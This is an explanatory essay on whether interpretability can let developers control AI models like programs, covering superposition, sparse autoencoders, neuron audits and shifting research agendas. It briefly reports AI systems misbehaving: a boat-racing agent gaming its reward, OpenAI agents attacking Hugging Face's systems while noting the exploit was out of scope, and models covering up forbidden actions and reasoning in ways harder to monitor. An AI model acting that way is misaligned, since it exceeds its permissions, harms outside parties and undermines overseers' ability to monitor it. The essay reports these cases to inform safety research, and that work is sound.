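# Controlling AI models from the inside: can interpretability make them work like programs?

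## What would it mean to treat a model as a program?

A large language model is a computer system that continues text. It computes how likely each possible next word-piece is, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude produce their answers this way. The code that runs this loop is ordinary software that a competent programmer can read. But whether the model answers in French, gets a sum right or refuses to help with a burglary depends on billions of numbers that the code loads from a file, and nobody chose those numbers one by one.

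Interpretability is the field that tries to work out what the numbers do. Many of its researchers mainly want to explain models or catch dangerous ones. Some hope to go further and work on a model roughly as an engineer works on software, by finding the part behind a behaviour, predicting what that part will do on the next input, and changing it.

### How text becomes activations

The first step is to split the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "Refund" might be one token, while a rarer word might be three or four. A large table maps each token to a vector, a list of often several thousand numbers. This vector is the starting value of the token's residual stream, the running vector that every layer of the model reads from and adds to.

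A layer is one stage of the calculation, and a large model has dozens of them in a stack. Each layer typically does two things. Attention moves information between positions, so that the vector at the word "it" can pick up something from "the toaster" earlier in the sentence. Then a bank of neurons works on each position separately. A neuron is one unit inside the layer, which switches on for certain inputs and adds a fixed vector to the residual stream. In the simplest design, if *x* is the residual stream at some position, the neuron has a list of reading weights *r* and a writing vector *w*, and it computes

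*a* = *f*(*r* · *x*), then adds *a* × *w* to the stream.

Here *r* · *x* means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and summing the products, and *f* is a simple function that returns zero, or nearly zero, unless that sum is large enough. A layer contains thousands of such neurons and adds up their contributions. After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into one score for every token in its vocabulary, then turns the scores into probabilities.

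A model's activations are the numbers it computes as it processes an input (the residual stream at every layer, and each neuron's *a*). They change from one input to the next. The weights, which include every *r* and *w*, the token table and attention's own numbers, stay the same.

Anyone with the file can look at all of this, but that doesn't help much by itself. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe activations as rich in information about a model's computation but, "as lists of raw numbers", opaque to a human reader. They trained a second system to turn activations into sentences. A more common approach is to look for features. A feature is a pattern of activations, usually a direction, that researchers take to stand for one concept. "Direction" has its ordinary geometric meaning.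 The further the vector for a passage extends in that direction, the more strongly the concept is present.

Features became popular because single neurons had disappointed people. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, tells the story from that company's side. As Amodei, in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), recounts, the team found a few neurons in language models with an obvious meaning, while the vast majority responded to a jumble of unrelated words and concepts. The team's explanation was superposition, the packing of more concepts into a network than it has neurons. Anthropic went on to extract more than 30 million features from one mid-sized commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet, and Amodei guesses that even a small model may hold a billion concepts or more. (That most neurons are a jumble is now in dispute: Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already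 Clean* (October 2026), offers the working hypothesis that people can understand most of them directly.)

### Where the weights come from

Training starts from random weights. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand*, the model predicts the next word in a snippet of text, a separate algorithm adjusts the weights to make the correct answer slightly more likely, and this repeats trillions of times. The usual measure of error is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. The error is about 2.3 if *p* is 0.1 and about 0.7 if *p* is 0.5. For each weight, the algorithm uses calculus to find the direction in which a tiny change would lower the error, then moves the weight a little that way.

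In later stages, developers train the model on sample conversations or reward answers that raters prefer. These stages use different scores but work in much the same way, by scoring the model's output and then slightly adjusting its weights.

These scores depend only on a model's outputs. A model that handled every sum through one mechanism would receive the same score as a model that used forty overlapping ones, provided their answers agreed. Two mechanisms can also match on every scored example in the training text and then produce different answers on the first unusual input. A developer who has seen only the scored outputs cannot tell which mechanism training produced.

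So developers shape a model indirectly. Amodei compares them to gardeners, who choose a plant's species and provide water, sunlight and a trellis. Developers choose the architecture, the broad type of data and the training algorithm. These choices roughly determine how the model develops, but not its exact form.

### A creature on a leash

This suggests a picture of a model as an animal on a leash. Nobody designed its internal workings. Developers trained it, trained it further until it behaved well, gave it instructions, and still monitor it in case it misbehaves.

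Jack Clark, another of Anthropic's founders, has most strongly compared AI to a creature. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, Clark (2025) told a conference audience that they were dealing with "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine", and that people must find a way to "tame it". He added that the technology is "more akin to something grown than something made". Clark explicitly says that his argument doesn't rest on a claim about consciousness. He is frightened because something complicated is going on inside these systems that their makers can neither fully explain nor predict.

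Clark's example of what goes wrong dates from 2016, when he and Amodei, then at OpenAI, wrote about a software agent that researchers had trained to play a boat-racing game for points. The boat circled in the middle of the course indefinitely, running over a high-scoring barrel, crashing, catching fire and going round for the barrel again, and never finished the race. The reward had shaped the agent's behaviour very effectively, but the designers had intended different behaviour, and they learned this by watching. Clark sees no real difference between that boat and a language model trained on a score that only roughly tracks being helpful.

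People across the field describe AI models as grown. Amodei credits this language to his co-founder Chris Olah, a pioneer of interpretability, who likes to say that these systems are "grown more than they are built". Josh Batson, also of Anthropic, makes the same contrast in TechSpot's *AI researchers are now studying LLMs as if they were living organisms*. In Axios' *AI creators race to understand their creations* (September 2026), Alex Mallen of the safety organisation Redwood Research notes that AI developers are much less able to design specific behaviours than developers of traditional software, then says, "You're sort of growing it".

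### A program with parts

In the other picture, a model is a program without its source code. Olah is a proponent of this picture too. His talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability* points out that training turns an objective directly into weights, with nothing like source code in between, and describes the field's task as turning the weights back into something like source code. He thinks the analogy is fairly deep, with a program's variables corresponding to neurons or features and its state at a given moment to the activations. One could add that the weights resemble a compiled program, which is complete and exact but nearly unreadable.

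In an interview with 80,000 Hours, the same man compared neural networks to an alien organism that had landed on Earth and could do things no human programmer knew how to write code for. I doubt this is a contradiction.

A person can think of a model as grown and also as a program, because the first view is about how the model came about and the second is about what people might do with it afterwards.

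Goodfire, which builds and sells interpretability tools, is the company most committed to the second picture. Its stated goal is AI that can be "understood, debugged, and shaped like software". Its chief executive, Eric Ho, explained the comparison in Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* (2025). Anyone building an application has to be able to understand, edit and debug it. Ho says these abilities seem "almost laughably basic" until one notices that nobody really has them for neural networks. He would like equivalents of the stack trace, which shows what code was running when a program failed, and the diff, which lists what changed between two versions. Goodfire has also proposed a training method in which, as the company describes it, developers attach meanings to a model's parts and use them to alter what it learns.

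These are aims, and Goodfire itself says that developers currently "can't meaningfully understand, debug, or shape what models learn". The slogan on its product page, *Build AI models the way you write software*, is advertising, not evidence that customers can do so. Ho concedes that success isn't guaranteed and that nobody knows how much of a model's behaviour will turn out to be explainable. He ends his essay by comparing training today to pouring fertiliser on a tree and letting it grow wild, and says he wants something closer to bonsai.

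His best argument for optimism is that researchers can examine a model more fully than biologists can examine a living thing. Biologists work with imperfect measurements, but a researcher with a model's file can record every activation, change any weight, and rerun the same input as often as the budget allows. Researchers therefore can't blame failure on imperfect measurements, but this access doesn't show that a compact explanation exists. Quanta Magazine similarly likens the available data to a perfect brain map with an electrode on each neuron, then observes that the numbers still "don't add up to an explanation".

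Not everyone in the field shares the goal of making models work like programs. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues, December 2025) reports that Google DeepMind's interpretability team has moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering and towards problems where it can measure progress directly.

### Control from outside and from inside

Control from the inside means setting a model's behaviour by acting on identified internal parts. Control from the outside relies only on prompts, training examples, rewards or supervision. Control is internal when a person has picked out a part, has some reason to think it does a particular job, and acts on it for that reason. Whether the weights change does not distinguish the two, since ordinary training changes them too.

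The tool for this is the intervention, a deliberate change to a model's activations or weights, made to study or control what the model does. A change to the weights lasts, while a change to the activations affects only the run in progress, which makes it useful for experiments. For example, a researcher can record some activations while the model processes one prompt, paste them into its processing of another, and see how the answer changes. Amodei's favourite example of an intervention is "Golden Gate Claude", a version of Claude in which Anthropic turned up the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. The model kept bringing up the bridge, even in unrelated conversations. This showed that a feature can drive behaviour, but the intervention was very blunt. If an engineer had only wanted the model to know more about bridges, most of the result would have been a side effect, meaning any change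 in behaviour beyond the intended one.

Developers could also read a model from the inside without controlling it from the inside. Amodei wants an "MRI for AI", a scan that finds a wide range of problems. In his analogy, developers then treat the problems with the usual techniques for training and aligning models, and scan again. This would help developers a great deal, but they would still be controlling the model from the outside. Barez (2026), in *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, complains that current methods "rarely connect understanding to action", and proposes a system in which users such as doctors or lawyers could question a model's behaviour and order a targeted correction.

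Ho uses the April 2025 ChatGPT update to argue for working inside the model, even though outside methods already work tolerably well. After the update, the chatbot flattered users extravagantly and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI's expert testers had felt before the release that something was off. According to Ho, they had no tool for tracing that impression to a cause, and the problem became clear only when users reported it. His suggestion that interpretability tools would have caught it is conjecture.

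A more recent case is harder to blame on poor testing. Axios reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a benchmark attacked the systems of Hugging Face, an outside company that runs a model-sharing platform. One agent's written reasoning described the exploit as "outside intended scope" and then concluded, "We should continue." The agent recognized the limit, at least in words, but the limit did not determine what it did.

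### What ordinary software offers

Suppose a shop lets its online assistant approve refunds of up to $200 and sends anything larger to a manager. In code, the rule might look like this:

```
REFUND_LIMIT = 200

def can_approve(amount):
    return amount <= REFUND_LIMIT
```

If the shop decides on $150 instead, a programmer changes one number in one line. The ease of this rests on four properties.

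1. An engineer can read the parts. A search for "refund" finds the limit, and a second search finds every place that uses it.
2. An engineer can predict behaviour on new inputs. Nobody needs to try $173.42 to know what the function returns for it.
3. An engineer can change one thing without disturbing the rest. The new limit leaves delivery times and the spelling of customers' names alone.
4. An engineer can check a change, and the change stays in place. A diff shows that one line is different, tests confirm the effect, and the number will still be 150 next month unless somebody edits it.

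Large programs don't fully meet this standard. Many engineers have changed one line in an old system and broken another part of it, such as invoicing. The standard is still fair, because engineers usually treat these failures as defects and have some idea how to repair them.

### The same rule in a model

Now suppose the shop has no such function. It trains a language model on several thousand past conversations in which staff followed the limit, and the model learns to approve small refunds and pass large ones to a manager. Something in the weights must produce this pattern, but no line contains the number 200, and the weights may not encode that number at all. If the past conversations included no refund between $180 and $230, a cut-off anywhere in that range would have earned the same score in training. The model could also have learned to respond to something that usually goes with large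 refunds, such as an angry customer or a mention of furniture.

A sensible shop would avoid the difficulty by keeping the function and letting the model only propose refunds, which ordinary code then accepts or rejects. This is the right answer for refunds because the rule concerns a number that code can check, but a rule against flattering or misleading customers involves no such number. The shop could also write the limit into the model's instructions and change it by editing one line of English, but how much that line counts when a customer argues with it would still depend on the weights. The refund limit is a useful example because it is about the simplest rule one could ask for, and even here the four properties are hard to achieve.

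To read the rule, a researcher would have to find the features for a refund request and for the amount, the parts that compare the amount with a limit, and the connections from there to the words "I've approved that". Together these would make up a circuit, a set of connected parts that carry out one task. Finding one circuit isn't enough, because there may be others. Quanta Magazine reports that models sometimes follow different procedures for variations of the same task, and that researchers have found many independent clusters of components doing exactly the same thing. The model might use different circuits for "$250" and "two hundred and fifty dollars".

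Prediction requires more than a good test score. Suppose the shop tests the model on 3,000 conversations and it gets every one right. By a standard rule of thumb (three divided by the number of trials), the shop can be about 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in a thousand. With 100,000 refund requests a year, that still allows for up to 100 wrong decisions. The estimate also applies only to conversations like the ones tested, not to untested cases such as a customer who asks for three refunds of $90, writes in Portuguese, or claims that the manager has already agreed. Someone who reads the two-line function can tell what it will do for any amount. An account of the model's internals would similarly have to let the shop predict which of those customers will get their money.

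A clean edit would change the refund limit to $150 and leave everything else as it was, including other uses of 200, such as free delivery on orders over $200, and the model's arithmetic and tone. The weights that encode the refund rule probably affect other behavior too, since nothing in training kept them separate. Knowing where the rule is stored may not be enough either. Quanta Magazine notes that even with strong evidence that a model stores a concept in one place, researchers can sometimes alter its knowledge of that concept by changing a different part of the model.

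The researcher would then have to check the edit. Comparing the old and new weight files is easy but nearly useless, because it shows which numbers changed and not how the change affects behaviour. The researcher would need grounds for believing that the old limit is gone and won't return when a customer phrases the request differently. Models can also compensate for damage. In what Quanta Magazine calls "emergent self-repair", other components took over the function of one that had been switched off. The edit also has to last. An edit to activations has to be reapplied on every run. An edit to the weights stays in the file, but the next round of training may change those weights again, and the file has no line marked "refund limit" where anyone could see that this had happened.

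## Can a trained network be read like source code?

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, two researchers who expect AI to be fairly easy to control, think neural networks can already be treated as programs. *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (Belrose, 2023) called them white boxes. It argued that people have full read and write access to a network's internals, so they can analyse and manipulate it like any computer program, "at essentially no cost". Pope and Belrose repeated the argument later that year in a joint essay, *AI is easy to control*.

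### What full access is worth

Belrose, like Eric Ho, compares AI models with living things. Electrodes reach only a tiny share of a person's 86 billion neurons, so parents and teachers have to work from the outside, with examples, rewards and punishments, and children sometimes rebel by doing the opposite. Belrose's main example of a white-box method is gradient descent, the training algorithm that slightly adjusts every weight to reduce the error. Belrose thinks it is almost impossible to trick. If a model were secretly planning to kill its user, the plan would be represented in the numbers that gradient descent works with. Training would almost surely weaken the plan, because gradient descent tends to favour the simplest solution that performs well, and the plan would not improve performance.

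Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thought the phrase about cost was crazy. He replied that a trained model is like a program with a billion unlabelled parameters and no documentation. He compared the situation to walking past a dumpster with a suitcase of money in it, which a passerby could take for free, but only if they knew it was there. He also guessed that most ordinary software engineers would call a terabyte of compiled code a black box, even though anyone can open it and step through it. Belrose answered that compiled code is a poor comparison because nobody can run gradient descent on it, whereas a developer can retrain a network with a trillion weights to do all sorts of things. Pope later said that the argument has almost nothing to do with interpretability and holds even if the person doing the training has no idea how the network works.

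So the two sides were largely arguing about different abilities. In *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, Byrnes (2023) proposed dropping the terms "black box" and "white box" and agreeing on two facts. First, anyone who trains a language model can view every weight and activation and run gradient descent on the weights, which nobody can do even with a mouse's brain. Second, if the model answers "apple", finding a satisfying intuitive explanation of why it didn't answer "banana" might take decades of work. By contrast, when an aeroplane tends to pitch left in thin air, its designers can usually explain why fairly soon, and programmers often need only minutes to explain odd behaviour in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system.

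Both facts are true, and Belrose's matters a good deal. Being able to copy, retrain and experiment on a network easily is a real advantage, but it isn't the same as being able to read the network. Although gradient descent uses every weight, the person running it sees only that the score goes up and learns nothing about how, so they are still controlling the network from the outside.

The claim that nothing can hide from gradient descent is also too strong. Take the simple neuron that computes *a* = *f*(*r* · *x*) and adds *a* × *w* to the residual stream, and let *g* be the vector describing how the error would change if the stream changed at that point. By the chain rule, the gradient for the writing vector *w* is *a* × *g*, and the gradient for the reading weights *r* is *f*′(*r* · *x*) × (*w* · *g*) × *x*. On an example where the neuron is inactive, *a* and *f*′ are both zero, so both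 gradients are zero and the example doesn't change the neuron. If the neuron is inactive throughout training, the gradient never changes it, regardless of what it would do on a later input. Many developers also shrink all weights slightly at each step, which would slowly weaken an inactive neuron, but this too happens regardless of what the neuron would have done. Belrose's appeal to simplicity may mean that such neurons are rare, but somebody still has to read a given model to check whether it contains one.

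### More concepts than neurons

Someone reading an unfamiliar program first finds out what its variables stand for. Researchers found early on that neurons, the obvious counterparts to variables in a network, don't always seem to stand for one thing. InceptionV1, an image-recognition network that was a standard test case in early interpretability research, had a neuron that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, meaning that it appears to have several unrelated functions.

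Language models looked worse. Cammarata, who now works at Goodfire, recalls two results from 2023. Anthropic's researchers studied a small one-layer model and rated how interpretable its neurons were on a scale up to 14. The median neuron got 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. A project Cammarata started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

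The leading explanation was superposition, in which the network represents each concept with a combination of neurons instead of a single neuron. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* gives a toy example in which neurons 1 and 2 firing together might mean cat, 1 and 3 might mean chair, and 2 and 3 might mean bread. With 10,000 neurons, pairs alone give about 50 million combinations.

A small example shows how a model can represent more concepts than it has numbers, and why this causes errors when concepts occur together. Suppose the residual stream had only two numbers and the model needed three concepts, "cat", "chair" and "bread". It could give each concept a direction in the plane, 120 degrees from the other two. A later neuron reads a concept by taking the dot product with its direction and setting negative results to zero. If only "cat" is present, at strength 1, its reading is 1. The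 dot products for "chair" and "bread" are the cosine of 120 degrees, or −0.5, so their readings are set to zero and all three are correct. But if "cat" and "chair" are both present at strength 1, each reads 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, half the correct value.

Larger models have room for far more concepts. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√4096, or 0.016, in magnitude, so they barely interfere. Such a space can hold many times 4,096 concepts as long as only a few are present at once. This is plausible for text, because any one concept, such as Colorado or password crackers, is absent from most sentences. But each concept is spread across many neurons, and each neuron takes part in many concepts, so someone who examines one neuron at a time sees many concepts mixed together.

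Cammarata describes the worst version of this as a knot. If the network could have combined its concepts in many almost equally good ways, a researcher learns almost nothing about two concepts from the fact that they share a neuron, and has to separate the concepts before studying any of them. By May 2023, separating them had become the main task of Anthropic's team. In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) wrote that the team's research was focused on resolving "the challenge of superposition".

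### How a sparse autoencoder tries to undo it

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a second, much simpler network that researchers train to rewrite each of the first network's activation vectors as a sum of a few features from a long list.

First the researchers run a great deal of text through the model and record the activations at one layer. Call one of these vectors *x*, and suppose it has 4,096 numbers. The SAE has a list of *m* features, perhaps 65,536 of them, each with its own reading weights *e*ᵢ and threshold *b*ᵢ. It computes how strongly each feature is present:

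*s*ᵢ = max(0, *e*ᵢ · *x* + *b*ᵢ)

Each feature also has a direction *d*ᵢ, and the SAE tries to rebuild the original vector by adding up the directions in proportion to their strengths, plus a constant vector *c*:

*x̂* = *c* + *s*₁*d*₁ + *s*₂*d*₂ + … + *s*ₘ*d*ₘ

Training adjusts all these weights to make the following loss as small as possible over the recorded activations:

*L* = |*x* − *x̂*|² + λ(*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ₘ)

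The squared term measures how far the rebuilt vector is from the real one. The other term charges a price λ for every unit of feature strength, which pushes most strengths to exactly zero. If λ is 0.5, a feature active at strength 3 costs 1.5, so it is worth having only if it lowers the squared error by more than 1.5. Researchers also hold each *d*ᵢ at length 1, since otherwise the SAE could dodge the price by making its strengths tiny and its directions long. (Some later versions drop the price and simply keep the *k* strongest features.)

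After training, a person or another model looks at the texts that activate a feature most strongly and gives the feature a label, such as "refund requests". If the superposition hypothesis is right and the training went well, the label will fit much better than any label for a single neuron would.

The formula rewards short descriptions of the activations but doesn't account for what the model's later layers do with them, so a feature can be useful for compression without being a unit that the model uses. The researcher also chooses *m*, and a longer list may split "refund requests" into "angry refund requests" and "refund policies". No fact about the model settles which list is right. If describing a faint pattern would add more to the penalty than it would remove from the error, the pattern stays in the error, *x* − *x̂*, and no feature describes it.

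That error turned out to be large. Researchers can measure it by replacing the model's activations with the SAE's version and letting the model carry on. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimated that inserting one of the best SAEs of the day at a single layer usually made the model predict text only about as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Studying a circuit would mean inserting SAEs at several layers at once, which could make the predictions even worse.

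Bushnaq thought that few people outside the field realised this, partly because of how papers reported it. As a model gets better, each further reduction in loss takes more training, so a rise in loss from 1.5 to 2.0 undoes much more training than a rise from 4.5 to 5.0. Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, agreed, and added that the usual score, "loss recovered", is misleadingly high because it compares the SAE with deleting the activations. Suppose a model has a loss of 2.0, the SAE raises it to 2.4, and deletion raises it to 10. The SAE then "recovers" 95% of the loss, which sounds nearly perfect, even though the model may have lost most of what it gained from training.

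These estimates are from 2024. Designs have improved since, but in December 2025 Nanda, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind still called the error significant and saw no sign that it would go away. They had spent much of 2024 on SAEs and later felt that the first six months had taught them little about whether the approach could ever give a readable version of any activation. They could show that one design had less error than another, but not how much error was acceptable or what a given amount would stop a researcher from learning.

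The team kept one use for SAEs, finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as a model's representation of whether it knows facts about a person or place. When researchers already know what they are looking for, the team recommends building a dataset for it instead. Work on SAEs continues elsewhere, including at Anthropic, where Der, Kamath and Thompson presented the turn-averaged SAE in *Circuits Updates* (June 2026).

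### Were the neurons readable all along?

Cammarata's October 2026 essay disputes the premise of this work. He thinks researchers, including himself, misread the evidence for superposition, and that most of the knots never existed.

Cammarata starts with a circuit that he and Olah found in InceptionV1 in 2019, which became the field's original example of the phenomenon. A car feature in one layer seemed to spread across a set of unrelated dog neurons in the next. They thought the car feature was stored there in a form that later neurons could recover. If so, some later neuron should detect this particular combination of dog neurons and respond to cars. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads the combination. It was the only such circuit he and Olah showed, and as far as he knows, nobody has published another with the right structure.

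Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1, in which almost none of the last layer's neurons had been easy to interpret. He kept the network's size and training data the same but added ordinary architectural improvements that other people had devised to help deep layers learn. In the retrained network, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The small versions had coarser neurons, such as one car neuron covering many kinds of car, which in larger versions split into neurons for specific cars. Superposition predicts instead that a network with too few neurons will represent unrelated things with the same neuron.

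This is good evidence about image classifiers but weaker evidence about language models, since InceptionV1 only has to sort pictures into about a thousand categories, and its last layer comes directly before the list of answers. For language models, Cammarata relies mainly on an audit of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba.

The audit counts "neuron poles", which come from the design of neurons in current language models. Such a neuron has two sets of reading weights, *p* and *q*, and computes

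*a* = *h*(*p* · *x*) × (*q* · *x*)

before adding *a* × *w* to the stream. The function *h* acts as a gate and is close to zero unless *p* · *x* is positive. When the gate is open, the sign of *q* · *x* decides whether the neuron adds its writing vector or subtracts it. The positive and negative ends can respond to quite different things, so it makes sense to judge them separately.

From preliminary audits, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and he and his colleagues don't yet understand 2–4%. They found similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters. He credits the large change from the 2023 figures to both better tools and more modern models.

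Cammarata acknowledges that the share of neurons with "one job" depends heavily on what that means, and that it changes with how far into weak activations the auditor looks. A neuron for Donald Trump responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people around him, and a neuron for the *Titanic* responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. The audit tool gave the *Titanic* neuron some "unrelated jobs" because it looked only at the preceding text and missed that the next word was often "boat". In sets that he examined more closely, counting only strong activations, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures, though the samples were small. He warns against relying too heavily on any of these numbers and says he included one because early readers felt lost without it.

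He attributes the offshoots to what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron developing during training starts responding to patterns related to those it already detects. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The combination looks random unless you have watched the neuron develop and seen the reason for each step.

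That would remove the knot, since things would share a neuron for a reason, but the neuron still wouldn't be as easy to use as a variable in a program. An engineer who meets the "do it yourself" neuron wants to know what will set it off tomorrow, and a neuron with a sensible history can still have a long and surprising list of triggers. Because "one job" allows for related offshoots, a strict auditor could also count two or three jobs in the same neuron. Even a small remainder is large in absolute terms. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons, hence some 3.3 million poles, and 2–4% of those poles is between 65,000 and 130,000.

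Goodfire's follow-up study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026), tests the idea more strictly on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that uses only some of its banks of neurons for each token. The first test silenced the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in each run, which raised the model's loss by 2.9%. If loss falls with roughly the twentieth root of training compute, as early measurements suggested, that is equivalent to losing a bit less than half of the compute. This isn't trivial, but it looks far better than Bushnaq's figure for SAEs, though the two figures come from different models. Strong activations therefore seem to account for most of what neurons do, and they are also the easiest for people to describe.

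Next, AI agents wrote a short description of each neuron. Given the description, a separate model acting as judge could tell passages on which the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text is easy to tell apart from such passages, however. If a neuron fires strongly on one passage in a thousand and the judge is wrong 5% of the time in either direction, fewer than 2% of the passages it flags will be ones on which the neuron fires strongly. In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its activations, in the range where it fires strongly, with those the judge predicted token by token from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired. In a third test, agents used the descriptions to write texts that made the neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens, which would have been hard to do with vague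 descriptions.

Tigges and colleagues make a more cautious claim than the title of Cammarata's essay. They write that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, and their results don't show that every neuron means one thing. They conclude that a neuron's important firings serve a few functions, which they call modes. For example, one neuron for Colorado has a rare mode for tornadoes.

All of this comes from Goodfire, which would benefit commercially if neurons turned out to be readable. A study from the Anthropic Fellows Program, which funds outside researchers to work with Anthropic's staff, therefore deserves some extra weight.

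### What a neuron writes

*Towards Monosemanticity* and similar work judged neurons mainly by what activates them. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) looks instead at what each neuron adds to the residual stream. Although a neuron may fire for many reasons, it can only add or subtract one fixed vector.

Their opening example is a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. It fires on a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on a question about the author of the fourth Gospel, and it contributes the word "John" both times. The neuron looks polysemantic if you consider only the topics of the questions, and an automated description based on what activates it doesn't mention John. The neuron works through its negative pole. Its gate opens only when *q* · *x* is negative, so it always subtracts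 its writing vector, and this subtraction favours "John".

The study translates such vectors into words with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. A Jacobian is a table of how much each number at one stage of a calculation would change if each number at an earlier stage changed slightly. The J-lens averages these tables over many positions in many texts. This gives each layer one fixed map from a vector in the stream to the words it tends to make more likely later on.

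People gave up on interpreting individual neurons partly because one neuron often fires on unrelated inputs. Shone and Dunlap find that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. People also worried that a model represents concepts differently from layer to layer, so that a label from layer 10 would be useless in layer 20. Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of them. Researchers had also found that facts seem to be spread over many neurons, and Shone and Dunlap likewise usually had to change many neurons before the model got a fact wrong. But those neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact, so a person could still follow how the model arrived at it.

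The 1% figure measures something narrower than what worried people in 2023. A researcher who knows that a neuron writes "John" still needs the list with both the Gospel and the password cracker on it to predict when the neuron will fire. The result also depends on the lens. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that some positions contribute very noisy tables that corrupt the J-lens's average, and built a better version that mostly discards them. A neuron could also write a second thing that no single word expresses, and a lens that reads out words might miss it. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, the same researchers try using neurons as detectors and for steering, which better tests whether the labels are any good.

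### Labels and logic

Suppose the neuron researchers are right and somebody has correctly labelled every neuron in the shop assistant that handles refunds. One neuron fires on large sums of money and pushes towards "I'll pass this to a manager". Another fires for loyal customers and pushes towards "I've approved that". If a loyal customer asks for $220, we can't predict the answer from these two labels, even though both are accurate. The answer depends on how strongly each neuron fires, how far its vector moves the final scores, and what thousands of other neurons add at the same time. Some of those neurons sit in later layers and respond to the summed output of earlier ones. Attention, which is not made of neurons, determines whether information about the amount reaches the position where the answer appears.

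Programmers face this problem with compiled software. Giving every variable in an unfamiliar program a sensible name helps a great deal, and is often most of the work, but they still have to trace the logic. In a network, a million and a half neurons make more than a trillion possible pairs. Most of these hardly interact, but the neurons' labels don't show which pairs do.

Tigges and colleagues do take a step towards the logic. They define a neuron's modes by its connections, meaning which earlier parts drive it and which later parts use its output, but they still explain only one neuron at a time. The best-known attempt to explain a whole behaviour is a 2022 study of how a small model completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". To account for that one word, the researchers needed a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads (the units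 that move information between positions), each with 64 channels, and they didn't try to explain the neurons.

### Two teams change course

By December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had dropped complete reverse-engineering as its main aim, in large part out of disappointment. Nanda and colleagues write that ambitious work, including their own, had progressed less than they hoped. Most of their techniques also struggled with the behaviour that now matters most, which is a large model reasoning at length and using tools in a complicated setting. An explanation of a circuit usually covers the calculation of a single token, but an agent produces thousands of tokens, picks each one partly at random, acts, and reads the results.

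They list several more obstacles: superposition, especially across layers; the persistent error of SAEs; and self-repair, which makes it harder to interpret any experiment that switches off part of a network. They had seen some progress on networks designed to be interpretable from the start, but no sign that these would become cheap enough for the most capable models.

If Cammarata is right, researchers could read the neurons directly, so superposition and the SAE error would mostly drop off this list. Self-repair and the long chains of sampled text would remain.

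The team also worried about fooling itself, so it ties each project to a task with a checkable result. In one task, some researchers train a hidden goal into a model, and others who don't know the goal try to find it. Nanda and colleagues would also judge ambitious work by what it achieves on tasks, not by how small its error is. They advise starting with the simplest method that might work. Their favourite example is an Anthropic audit in which a vector from a single pair of prompts worked, and SAEs did no better.

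None of this shows that full understanding is impossible. The team says ambitious goals might be reached with time and investment, and calls them one bet among several. It wants its own work to pay off within about ten years and cares most about the next two to five, because it thinks very powerful AI could arrive in that time. Someone who expects to have thirty years could accept all of the team's evidence and still pursue full understanding. Nanda himself sounded more pessimistic in an interview with Robert Wiblin, where he called the field's most ambitious vision probably dead and said he saw no path to deeply and reliably understanding what AI systems are thinking.

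Anthropic's team announced a similar shift on 3 December 2026, ten days after Shone and Dunlap's posts on another company blog. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the old agenda was to fully understand a network's mechanisms by breaking the network into interpretable components and describing how they interact. The team now focuses on work that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

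Lindsey's reasons have more to do with urgency. Developers have so far caught many problems by reading what a model writes while it reasons, but this is becoming less reliable. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Models have also attacked real people's systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and somebody has to find out why, which often depends on knowing what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Lindsey adds that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proven difficult, whereas turning its internal activity into text, as natural language autoencoders do, is proving tractable.

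### The case for full understanding

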